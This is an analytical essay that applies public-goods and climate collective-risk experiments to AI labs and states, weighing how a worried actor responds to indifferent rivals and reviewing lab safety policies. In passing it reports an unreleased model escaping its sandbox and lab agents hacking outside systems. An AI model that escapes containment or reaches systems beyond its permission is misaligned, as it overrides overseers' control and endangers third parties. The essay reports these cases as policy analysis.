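If a lab or state worries about an AI catastrophe and its rivals do not, it resembles a high-valuation player in a mixed group. It believes it gains more than they do from anything that lowers the risk, no matter who lowers it. But the experimental results apply to AI only to the extent that the rest of the game fits. The table lists the parts of the linear game and their closest counterparts in AI.

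| Part of the game | Counterpart in AI | Main mismatch | Likely effect on contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Safety work, delay, forgone capability | Some safety work pays for itself, while delay can cost a lab its lead | More profitable safety work, less delay |
| Public good | Lower risk of catastrophe | Most of those who benefit are not players | Higher if labs and states care about outsiders |
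| Marginal return | How much an actor believes it gains | Actors disagree about the size of the risk | Lower from indifferent actors, unless they change their minds |
| Rounds | Successive models, budgets and rules | Nobody knows which round is the last, and a catastrophe could end the game | Unclear |

### Disputed risks instead of known returns

When an experimenter promises a player 0.75 for every token in the project, nobody doubts that the project pays. Without such a promise, labs and states each act on their own estimates of the risk, which differ widely.

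Suppose a worried lab thinks that a token worth 1, if spent on safety, returns 0.75 to itself and to each of its two rivals, or 2.25 in total. The rivals think it returns 0.10 to each lab, or 0.30 in total, so in their view spending it wastes 0.70.

Low-valuation players in the experiments knew that the group gained from every token contributed, so they could give out of generosity or a sense of fairness. A rival that thinks safety work achieves almost nothing lacks these reasons. In Norwich, even the players who most closely matched others' contributions seemed to stop when matching would help nobody. The experiments therefore probably overstate how much indifferent labs and states will contribute.

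Disagreement about the risks also makes it harder to agree on fair shares. The worried lab thinks all three benefit equally, so it can reasonably ask for equal contributions. Its rivals can reply that whoever wants the good most should contribute the most. Players in the experiments also disagree about fairness, but they agree on the returns.

New evidence could persuade a rival lab or state that the risk is larger than it thought, whereas a player's return in the experiment is fixed, at 0.30 or 0.75 for example. Persuasion may be one of the best options a worried actor has, but the standard game leaves it out. The game also leaves out bluffing. An AI lab may understate its estimate of the risk to justify doing less.

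### Uncertain returns and rare disasters

Experimenters have studied a milder problem, in which returns are uncertain but players usually know the odds. Vesely and Wengström (2025), in *Increased cooperation in stochastic social dilemmas*, review experiments in which the project's return is risky but the tokens players keep are safe. Players in these experiments typically contribute less than, or about as much as, they do when the return is fixed.

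How much people contribute seems to depend partly on the worst possible return. Levati, Morone and Fiore found that people gave less when the return for the whole group could be either high or low. As Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2024) recount in *Cooperation is unaffected by the threat of severe adverse events*, a follow-up by Levati and Morone showed that this uncertainty need not reduce giving if the group gains from contributions even at the lower return. Someone who thinks safety work might achieve nothing is in the first situation, where people gave less.

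For labs, the equivalent of keeping tokens is also risky, because an expensive new model may fail to sell. Vesely and Wengström's own experiment is closer to this. Their 160 participants in Vienna played in groups of four, with a marginal return of 0.5. In two versions, all tokens, kept or contributed, had a 25% chance each round of being worth four times their usual value and were otherwise worth nothing. Players either had separate draws or shared one draw with their group.

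Without this risk, contributions fell by about 0.77 tokens a round over the first ten rounds. They did not fall when players had separate draws, and fell by only 0.18 a round when the group shared one. A shared draw makes it impossible to spread risk, so Vesely and Wengström's initial idea that people might give for that reason can't explain why contributions also fell more slowly in those groups. They tested several other explanations, and none fit the results. The experiment had only 40 groups and no plan registered in advance, so it gives a modest reason to expect contributions to decline more slowly when both options are risky.

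Bilancini and colleagues studied a rare disaster instead. They put 1,280 American adults into groups of 40 for a single decision, with a return of only 0.05. Participants had about 60 points and could give up to 20. In three of the four versions, each person had a 2.5% chance of losing 40 points. Depending on the version, the loss hit members independently, hit either the whole group or nobody, or hit exactly one member.

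People gave 59% of the points they were allowed to give when there was no threat, and slightly but not significantly more when there was one. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about 1.8 points, so a big effect is unlikely. But AI safety work is supposed to make a loss smaller or less likely, and contributions in the experiment did neither. The result is therefore evidence that a background threat does not make people more generous, but it doesn't show how much they would give to remove the threat.

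Reducing AI risk benefits billions of people, so even a worried lab receives only a tiny part of the total benefit. Participants in Bilancini and colleagues' experiment got back a twentieth of each point they gave, yet fewer than one in ten gave nothing. A small personal share of the benefit therefore need not prevent giving, at least when people decide once and the sums are small.

A more immediate threat may have more effect. *Anticipatory Threat Mitigates the Breakdown of Group Cooperation* reports that 105 people in groups of three free-rode less when facing possible electric shocks. Executives and officials probably experience AI risk more like the small chance of a loss that Bilancini and colleagues described to their participants, but a serious accident could change that.

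### What a lab gives up

Contributions to AI safety differ in kind, unlike the identical tokens in the experiments. Some safety work makes a product more reliable and so earns money for the lab that does it, which puts that lab in the position of a player with a return above 1. Labs indifferent to safety will also do this work, so it is poor evidence that a lab would make a sacrifice. Delaying a model or leaving out a dangerous capability is closer to giving up a token.

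In the experiment, a kept token also harms nobody. An AI lab that saves money on safety may spend it on faster development, which could raise the risk for everyone. A worried lab's spending on safety may then only offset the risk its rival adds. If the worried lab expects this, it has less reason to contribute than a high-valuation player whose groupmates merely keep their tokens.

### When safety helps only past a threshold

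In the linear game every contribution helps, but safety work might help only once enough labs and states have done enough of it. This could be the case if, for example, a single careless lab can cause the catastrophe. Climate change researchers use a game with this kind of threshold, called the collective-risk game.

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues, 2017) describes the original version of the game by Milinski and colleagues. Six players start with €40 each and can put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches €120, they keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they have a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing that money, depending on the treatment.

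Suppose the probability is 90%, and the fund needs €20 more from the last player, who still has €40. Giving leaves that player with €20 for certain. Refusing leaves a 10% chance of keeping €40, which is worth €4 on average. Even a selfish player should give. In general, completing the fund is worth up to:

probability of loss × endowment

That is €36 at a probability of 90%, but €4 at 10%. A threshold can therefore make giving rational for someone who thinks the risk is high, while hardly changing the choice of someone who thinks it is low.

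Now suppose the players disagree about the probability. If three believe it is 90% and three believe it is 10%, selfish players would pay at most 3 × 36 + 3 × 4 = €120. They could only just reach the target, and each worried player would have to give nine times as much as each of the others. If only two are worried, the maximum is €88, so no way of sharing the cost is worthwhile for everyone.

Players in the experiments all knew the probability of loss. Even when it was 90%, only about half of Milinski and colleagues' groups reached the target. All of Vicens and colleagues' groups reached it, including those whose members started with different amounts, from €20 to €60. But the poorest members gave 71% of their money, while the richest gave 47%. Part of that gap arose because a player with €60 could give no more than €40.

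Inequality was more harmful in another experiment, where groups that missed the target faced a 50% chance of losing everything. *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* reports that groups with unequal endowments were less likely to succeed, but that groups succeeded much more often when players could announce how much they intended to give. It makes sense that announcements help in a threshold game, because a player who expects the others to fall short has no selfish reason to give.

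An experiment at the Nuffield Centre for Experimental Social Sciences in Oxford is especially relevant because its players differed in how exposed they were to the loss. Cooperation collapsed when poorer players also faced a greater risk, because richer players, who were less at risk, gave a smaller share of their money. Participants who were more sceptical about climate change also cooperated less. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people bring their beliefs about a real danger into a game about it.

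These experiments also give everyone a precise target, whereas nobody knows how much safety work is enough. Suppose the target in the six-player game is equally likely to be anywhere between €60 and €180, and failure still means a 90% chance of loss. If everyone has given €20, one more euro lowers the chance of losing by 0.75 percentage points, which is worth 15 cents to each player, or 90 cents to the group. A euro kept is worth 55 cents on average, because the group has a 55% chance of avoiding the loss. As in the linear game, giving the extra euro benefits the group but leaves the giver worse off. A threshold therefore helps the worried actor most when everyone knows roughly where it is.

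### When the worried actor is rich or poor

The actors who worry most about AI may have either more or less money, chips and staff than the indifferent ones. Single experiments on unequal endowments gave mixed results, so the best evidence is now *Cooperation across the inequality divide* (Suchon and Théroude, 2025), which pooled the individual decisions of 7,650 participants from 24 published studies. Groups with equal endowments contributed 58.6% of their tokens, compared with 45.6% for groups with unequal endowments.

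Richer players were mainly responsible for the difference. They gave 43.2% of their endowments, compared with 55.3% for poorer players and 58% for members of equal groups. The gap also widened with inequality:

| Level of inequality | Poorer players give | Richer players give |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 56.2% | 52.6% |
| High | 50.5% | 30.7% |

A richer player can still give more tokens. If one player has 40 tokens and another has 20, the overall averages imply contributions of about 17 and 11. Suchon and Théroude found the widening gap both with and without punishment, and whether players earned their endowments or received them by chance. They did not find it in the first round, so it seems to develop as players respond to one another. The comparison between levels of inequality is made across studies that may also differ in other ways, but it covers a far wider range of inequality than any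 single experiment.

For AI, this means that a large budget does not by itself lead an actor to give a large share of it. It also matters whether the rich actors are the worried ones. *The poor, the rich and the middle class* (Derbyshire, Drouvelis and Grosskopf, 2025) varied endowments and returns together, so that the richest members had the highest returns in some groups and the lowest in others.

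When the richest members gained most from the project, contributions rose with endowment and return. The usual fairness arguments lead to the same conclusion in this case, since the same people can best afford to pay and have the most to gain. When the richest members gained least, those in the middle gave more than either the rich members with low returns or the poor members with high returns. Both groups expected others to give more than they themselves gave. The rich can argue for paying less because they benefit little, and the poor because they have little money.

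A worried lab with few resources and rich, indifferent rivals is in the second kind of group. Its high valuation may not lead it to give more than a moderately worried, medium-sized lab would. It is unclear whether repetition helps. The working paper by Derbyshire, Drouvelis and Grosskopf (2022), also called *The Poor, the Rich and the Middle Class*, reports that the differences between types disappeared over time in these groups. The version published in 2025 reports similar results over 15 rounds and in the one-time game.

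### Racing for first place

In a public goods game, players are paid for their tokens, regardless of how they rank in their group. Labs and states often care about being first. A lab that slows down may lose customers, staff or military advantage to its rivals, in addition to what it gives up directly by slowing down. Andreoni's student participants likewise gave less when he paid them by rank.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a race directly in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each further round had a 20% chance of being the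 last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was proportional to how often that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% for someone who always did. In a nine-round race, the average length, these rules give each player the following expected earnings:

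| Maximum risk | Both always choose Safe | Both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 |

At the two higher risks, both players would therefore do much better if both stayed safe. But participants often chose Unsafe even at 90%, and no less often than at 60%. Their general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either.

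The rival's last move was a better predictor. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were almost twice as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. This looks like conditional cooperation, and it would work against a worried lab whose rivals start out reckless. Unlike the high-valuation players in most public goods games, that lab would have a selfish reason to copy its rivals, because staying safe could mean losing the race.

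The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two main analyses. The estimates also imply that the effect disappears, or slightly reverses, after a player chose Unsafe against a Safe rival. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests found nothing, and they warn that the patterns may not be causal.

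The game also contains no public good. Unsafe choices endangered only the player who made them, while an AI catastrophe would harm rivals and bystanders too. When others bear most of the harm, selfish players have even less reason to be careful, though players who care about others may have more reason. An experiment with the same race and a shared risk would show which effect is stronger.

### Who decides and what rivals can see

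Most participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online, and each decided alone about a small sum. In an AI lab or government, several people discuss the decision, and those who make it rarely pay for it themselves. They may spend an organisation's money more readily than their own, or may feel that they owe investors or voters the best result. None of the experiments described so far tests either possibility with teams or policy professionals.

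Students in the experiments probably give some of their money because they misunderstand the payoffs. An AI lab with lawyers and financial analysts is less likely to make that mistake.

AI labs also have trouble seeing one another's contributions, whereas players in experiments usually learn exactly what their groupmates gave. A lab can publish its safety research, but rivals can't easily tell whether it has delayed a model or decided not to build one. Fellner and colleagues found hints that more productive players gave more when others could see which type of player had made each contribution, so poor visibility may remove one reason to give.

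Hidden effort also makes rivals look less cooperative than they are. Suppose a lab updates its expectations by Fischbacher and Gächter's formula for how students updated theirs. It expects its rivals to give 8 tokens and they do, but it sees only 4. If it treats hidden effort as no effort, its expectation falls to about 6.3 in one round, whereas with full visibility it would have stayed at 8. Labs that match one another could therefore reduce their efforts even though none has free-ridden.

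### Losses that nobody can undo

A laboratory group that stops cooperating loses some money but can cooperate again, as Andreoni's stable groups did after the surprise restart. An AI catastrophe might leave nobody to try again, or leave one actor so far ahead that the others' choices no longer matter.

Abou Chakra, Bumann and colleagues (2018), in *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*, simulated a collective-risk game in which losses could strike in any round. Contributions lowered the risk in later rounds but could not recover what players had already lost. Waiting worked only when players knew when the danger would come and could remove it in time. When the timing was uncertain or losses could recur, self-interested players did better by contributing early, whether or not they differed in wealth.

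These results come from simulated players, and people do not reliably behave this way. In Milinski and colleagues' experiment, groups gave too little until the end, and those that succeeded had to catch up in the last rounds. The groups in Vicens and colleagues' experiment gave more than they needed at first, then gave less once they were safe. The simulation also assumes that everyone faces a known risk, but a worried lab may see good reason to act early while its rivals see no reason to act at all.

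Irreversible losses also make it more dangerous to stop contributing in protest. In the Amsterdam experiment on privileged groups, a high-valuation player who held back 10 tokens lost 5 and could resume giving in the next round. A lab that suspends its safety work to pressure its rivals may suffer an irreversible loss before it can resume. Worried labs may therefore withdraw less readily than high-valuation players do in experiments, but rivals who know this can free-ride with less fear of retaliation.

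## Applying the results to a worried lab or state with indifferent rivals

If the experimental results carry over to AI, a lab or state that fears a catastrophe will do more to prevent one than its indifferent rivals do, but less than it thinks the danger warrants. It will probably do even less once it sees its rivals holding back. All of this is inference, because the experiments studied individuals playing for small sums, not labs or governments.

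| Prediction | Laboratory evidence | What must also be true of AI | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does more than its rivals | High-valuation players usually gave more than their groupmates in repeated games, often only slightly more | Fear of a catastrophe works like a higher return | Likely |
| It does less than it thinks the danger warrants | High-valuation players rarely gave everything, even when giving earned them money | Safety costs something the actor wants to keep | Very likely |
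| It does less again when rivals hold back | People planned to give less if others did, and two small experiments observed this in strongly interested players | The actor can see what rivals do and does not fear an irreversible loss too much | More likely than not |

The gap in safety work between a worried lab and its rivals could be wider than in the experiments, because a rival that doubts the risk sees little point in such work. The second prediction is the most likely to hold but the least informative, since almost any lab with a budget does less than it thinks ideal. The third is the most likely to be wrong, because a lab that fears an irreversible loss may tighten its safeguards in response to its rivals loosening theirs.

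### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding which safeguards a dangerous model needs. It said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

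As written, this is conditional cooperation. OpenAI would do less if a rival did less, but still more than the rival, much as high-valuation players in Konstanz planned to give about one token when the others gave none. But in the linear game every withheld token hurts the group, while OpenAI promises to relax its safeguards only if doing so adds little risk. Relaxing them can add little risk only if they no longer do much good, for example because the least careful lab determines how much danger everyone faces. A lab in that position may still want to contribute but think its contribution no longer achieves anything.

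Anthropic changed its policy more radically. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February 2026. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

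The two lists are unusually direct evidence for the second prediction, because a worried lab has written down both what it thinks the danger warrants and what it will do alone. The lists are nearly the same for AI that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, where Anthropic expects to meet the standard it proposes for the industry. They differ for AI that could do the work of top research teams. Anthropic promises ambitious security research, records of all critical development work and outside review, but it does not guarantee that such a model will be safe.

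Cost probably explains part of this difference. Anthropic (2026) said that it had been able to afford its current safeguards alone, but that much stronger ones might be impossible without collective action. It cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, described the highest standard of security against theft as "currently not possible".

Anthropic also listed situations in which its conduct will depend on competitors, but the list leaves out the case in the last row of this table.

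| Situation when a highly capable model arrives | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or until it loses the lead |
| All close competitors have strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
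| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

Anthropic's list of cases for a pause omits the one in which a worried lab has careless rivals. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it might pause in other circumstances too. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases the list does not cover, but it does not promise one.

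### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, the political climate had become hostile to regulation, and the strictest requirements were very hard to meet alone. In the policy, it also described a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

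But Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the commitment because of what it expected rivals to do, so its decision is weak evidence for the third prediction, which is about how an actor responds after seeing rivals hold back. The decision more closely resembles the lower unconditional contributions in Konstanz, which may have come from pessimism about the other players.

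The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* warned of a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which encourages labs to loosen their commitments further. Partial matching had a similar effect on contributions among the students in Zurich.

In November 2026, the center organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. By the center's count, more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. The number of signatures is a measure of how much trust Anthropic lost through that decision, but it isn't evidence of why the company made it.

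### Pausing alone, then asking for shared limits

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 fits the third prediction less well. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where OpenAI was running it. OpenAI also said that its new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Anthropic saw no need to pause.

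OpenAI therefore took a costly step before its rivals did. It may have acted mainly for itself, since a company whose model has just escaped has to worry about lawsuits, customers and regulators. That would make the pause partly a private investment. The company soon began asking others to join. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs during a staff meeting in September.

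On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A lab could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They argued that cautious labs would otherwise fall behind, and said that OpenAI had paused its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

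OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already published the company's scores. Four days after the proposal, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores, "responding in kind", and offered to work on shared measures. But he objected to using perplexity alone as a limit, because it does not reflect the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

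This exchange is the clearest case of matching among the labs, and it took less than two weeks. It shows that a lab will reveal something when a rival does, but doing so is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model.

### What would separate the motives

Conditional cooperation is only one possible reason for a lab to make its safeguards depend on what its rivals do. Commercial pressure would have much the same effect, except that it would also lead a lab to cut safety when all its rivals were careful. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, was resigning because he thought both cared more about beating competitors than about safety, though this is only one insider's judgement.

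A lab might also do less because it now thinks the danger is smaller. Anthropic's stated reasons don't support that explanation. The company wrote that it could no longer argue strongly that its models' biological risks were low, but also could not show that they were high. Changed beliefs are a better explanation for OpenAI's pause, which followed direct evidence that a model could escape.

The least charitable explanation is that the lab is using careless rivals as an excuse. A lab that wants to do more but cannot do so alone should welcome rules that bind everyone. In April, Fortune (2026) quoted Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who praised some of OpenAI's policy ideas. But he also pointed to its executives' role in Leading the Future, a political committee that lobbies for policies the industry likes. Their role is grounds for suspicion but not proof, because an executive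 can support shared limits and still oppose a particular bill.

The public documents are not enough to tell these explanations apart, because a lab would cite its rivals under most of them. Internal forecasts from before the policy changed would help. If the lab's estimate of the danger had fallen, changed beliefs would be the likely cause. If the lab had only come to expect less of its rivals, the case for conditional cooperation would be stronger. Another test will come if Anthropic gains a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot show that it has contained the risk. It has promised to delay in that case, whereas a company driven by revenue would want to sell the model.

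It would also help to see how the lab responds when its rivals contribute more. A conditional cooperator should then restore some of the contribution it cut, while a lab that was using its rivals as an excuse would keep its contribution low and cite another reason or a different rival.

### Are the rivals indifferent?

Both companies describe themselves as worried. In November 2025, OpenAI called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" and said that leading labs should agree on shared safety principles. So the best-documented cases are two worried labs that each doubt the other will do enough, which is closer to a uniform group of pessimists than to a mixed group. This improves the prospects for cooperation, because credible assurances can do much more to make pessimists cooperate than to make indifferent labs cooperate.

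There is little evidence that rivals are indifferent. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and a low grade could reflect indifference, few resources or a different view of the danger. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral said that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. It also argued that letting a handful of companies decide what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. Mistral is worried about a different risk, and may not respond to arguments about catastrophe.

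The best evidence against assuming that rivals are indifferent comes from Moonshot, a Chinese lab. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, as The Next Web reported in October 2026 in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had.

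That is a modest sacrifice, and the company may have made it to avoid regulation or reassure customers. But few steps by any lab show so clearly how much capability it gave up. A worried American lab that treated every Chinese competitor as a free-rider would have missed this sacrifice, and might therefore have done less itself.

### States that fear falling behind

The American government's position also depends on a rival. In November 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* that President Trump did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later, Trump told foreign leaders that the dangers needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...*. These statements are consistent with either conditional cooperation or a desire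 to win. To distinguish between these motives, we would need to know whether Washington would accept stricter rules if Beijing did the same.

For now, the administration relies on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump in September. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

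These deadlines will be a modest test of the labs' motives. If all six comply, a lab that held back only because of the other five should be willing to go beyond the minimum. If it does only the minimum, commercial pressure becomes a more likely explanation for why it held back, although the lab could still point to competitors outside the accord.

The European Union has done more to bind the companies. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. But European officials also fear falling behind. In November, the EU's envoy for industrial AI called for Europe to raise its share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030,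 as EUbusiness reported in *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth*.

Europe has strong rules but few leading developers. It resembles a worried player with a small endowment, except that it can fine richer players when they sell in its market. Moonshot and DeepSeek are companies, so their conduct doesn't show whether the Chinese government would match American or European safeguards. Treating China as indifferent on that evidence would be a guess, and could discourage offers that would test whether it is.

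### What a worried actor can do

The experiments suggest six ways to respond to rivals who hold back.

| Option | Most relevant experimental result | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | In privileged groups in Amsterdam, one member provided most of the good, but the others gave no more because of it | The actor can afford the cost without losing its influence |
| Promise to match | Most people give more when they know that others will | Rivals value what the actor would add |
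| Make effort visible | More productive players seemed to give more when others could trace contributions to their type | A measure that captures the sacrifice and is hard to game |
| Persuade rivals of the risk | Players usually gave more in repeated games when their own return was higher | Evidence that rivals trust |
| Reward or penalise | Punishment raised contributions in mixed groups, but less than in uniform ones | A reward or penalty larger than the rival's cost |
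| Form a coalition | Players bound by a majority vote gave in 94% of cases | Binding commitments and someone to check them |

**Acting alone** is the only option that needs nobody's consent. It makes most sense for safety work that also pays for itself, and for a lab with a comfortable lead. A contribution can also pay for itself if others follow, as it did for high-valuation leaders in Munich. A player with a marginal return of r breaks even if the others respond to each token with:

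(1 − r) / r tokens

A player with a return of 0.75 breaks even on contributing a token if doing so leads others to contribute an extra third of a token in total. Anthropic's 2023 policy may have had this kind of effect, since the company says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. But Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's pause in August 2026. One case of each proves little, but rivals may plausibly copy a policy document more readily than a pause. Acting alone fails if the worried lab or state falls so far behind that its caution no longer affects the most dangerous systems.

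**Promising to match** works much better with worried rivals than with indifferent ones. The same formula gives the number of tokens a worried lab must offer a selfish rival for each token the rival gives. A rival with a return of 0.50 wants one token, while a rival that thinks its return is only 0.10 wants nine. A lab with a return of 0.75 would lose 2.25 by giving those nine tokens and gain 0.75 from the rival's one. Threatening to withdraw is just as weak against an indifferent rival, which thinks it would lose almost nothing. A promise can also fail between two worried labs if each waits for the other to go first, or if each overlooks what the other is already doing.

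**Making effort visible** addresses the last of these problems. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's scores would show competitors more clearly where it stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Labs can satisfy a visible measure and still keep advancing in other ways. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that open-weight models (those anyone can download) with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If this also holds for the leading labs, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, partly because a cap would push labs to work harder on everything it leaves out. Labs could then appear to be keeping their promises while the danger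 grew.

**Persuading rivals** may achieve the most, because a rival that shares the worry needs much less inducement. It requires evidence that rivals can't dismiss as self-serving, which is hard to produce. Anthropic, for example, had hoped that its capability thresholds would create agreement about the risks, but its tests were too ambiguous, and models improved faster than it could complete the longer studies. An accident would be more convincing, but by then it might be too late. Persuasion can also backfire if a rival concludes that powerful AI is closer than it thought and speeds up.

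### Paying, penalising and joining forces

**Rewarding** a rival means giving it something in return for being careful, such as computing power, safety research or access to a market. A worried lab with a return of 0.75 would pay up to 0.75 for each token its rival contributes. A rival with a return of 0.50 would accept anything above 0.50, so they can make a deal, but a rival with a return of 0.10 would want at least 0.90. Two self-interested players can make such a deal only if their returns add up to more than 1. Rewards therefore work better when combined with persuasion. If the worried lab could convince the second rival that the rival's own return was 0.30 instead of 0.10, they could make a deal. Rewards also give rivals a reason to pretend to be indifferent, so that they can demand more.

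It takes a larger fine to make an indifferent rival contribute than a moderately worried one. A selfish player who gets back 0.10 from each token contributed will contribute only if the expected fine for withholding a token exceeds 0.90. If the return is 0.50, the expected fine only has to exceed 0.50. Labs have few ways to impose such penalties on one another, but states can impose fines and restrict market access. The European Commission may soon do so. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI after their agents hacked outside systems.

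A penalty can fall on companies that say they fear catastrophe and believe they have done more than their share. In the laboratory, members of mixed groups who could retaliate were more likely to start feuds. A state may also retaliate if it suspects a rival of using safety rules to protect its own industry.

**Forming a coalition** is the most promising option when at least two powerful actors are worried. Suppose three labs can each give one token. The worried lab thinks it gets back 0.75 for every token given by any lab, and the other two think they get back 0.10. If all three give, the worried lab gains 1.25 and the others each lose 0.70 by their own estimates, so even its whole gain could not compensate them both. But if two of the labs have returns of 0.75 and both give, each gains at least 0.50 whatever the third does, so they can start without waiting for an indifferent rival.

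By their own accounts, OpenAI and Anthropic could be such a pair. But two labs can gain from a coalition only if their safeguards reduce the danger even when other labs don't join. If the risk depends on the least careful lab, or if an outsider can use the delay to take the lead, the pair may slow their own work without reducing the danger. They would then need the third lab to join, and probably a state to compel it.

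Agreeing on terms is also difficult. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find it hard to get all the leading developers to agree on how to slow down. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reported Pachocki as saying that such an agreement would need shared safety standards that do not yet exist.

Coalition members in the experiments knew exactly what they were voting for and could not back out. But an AI lab could sign OpenAI's proposal in its present form and still free-ride. The audits due under the White House accord could partly fill this gap if the auditors are independent and rivals can see their findings.
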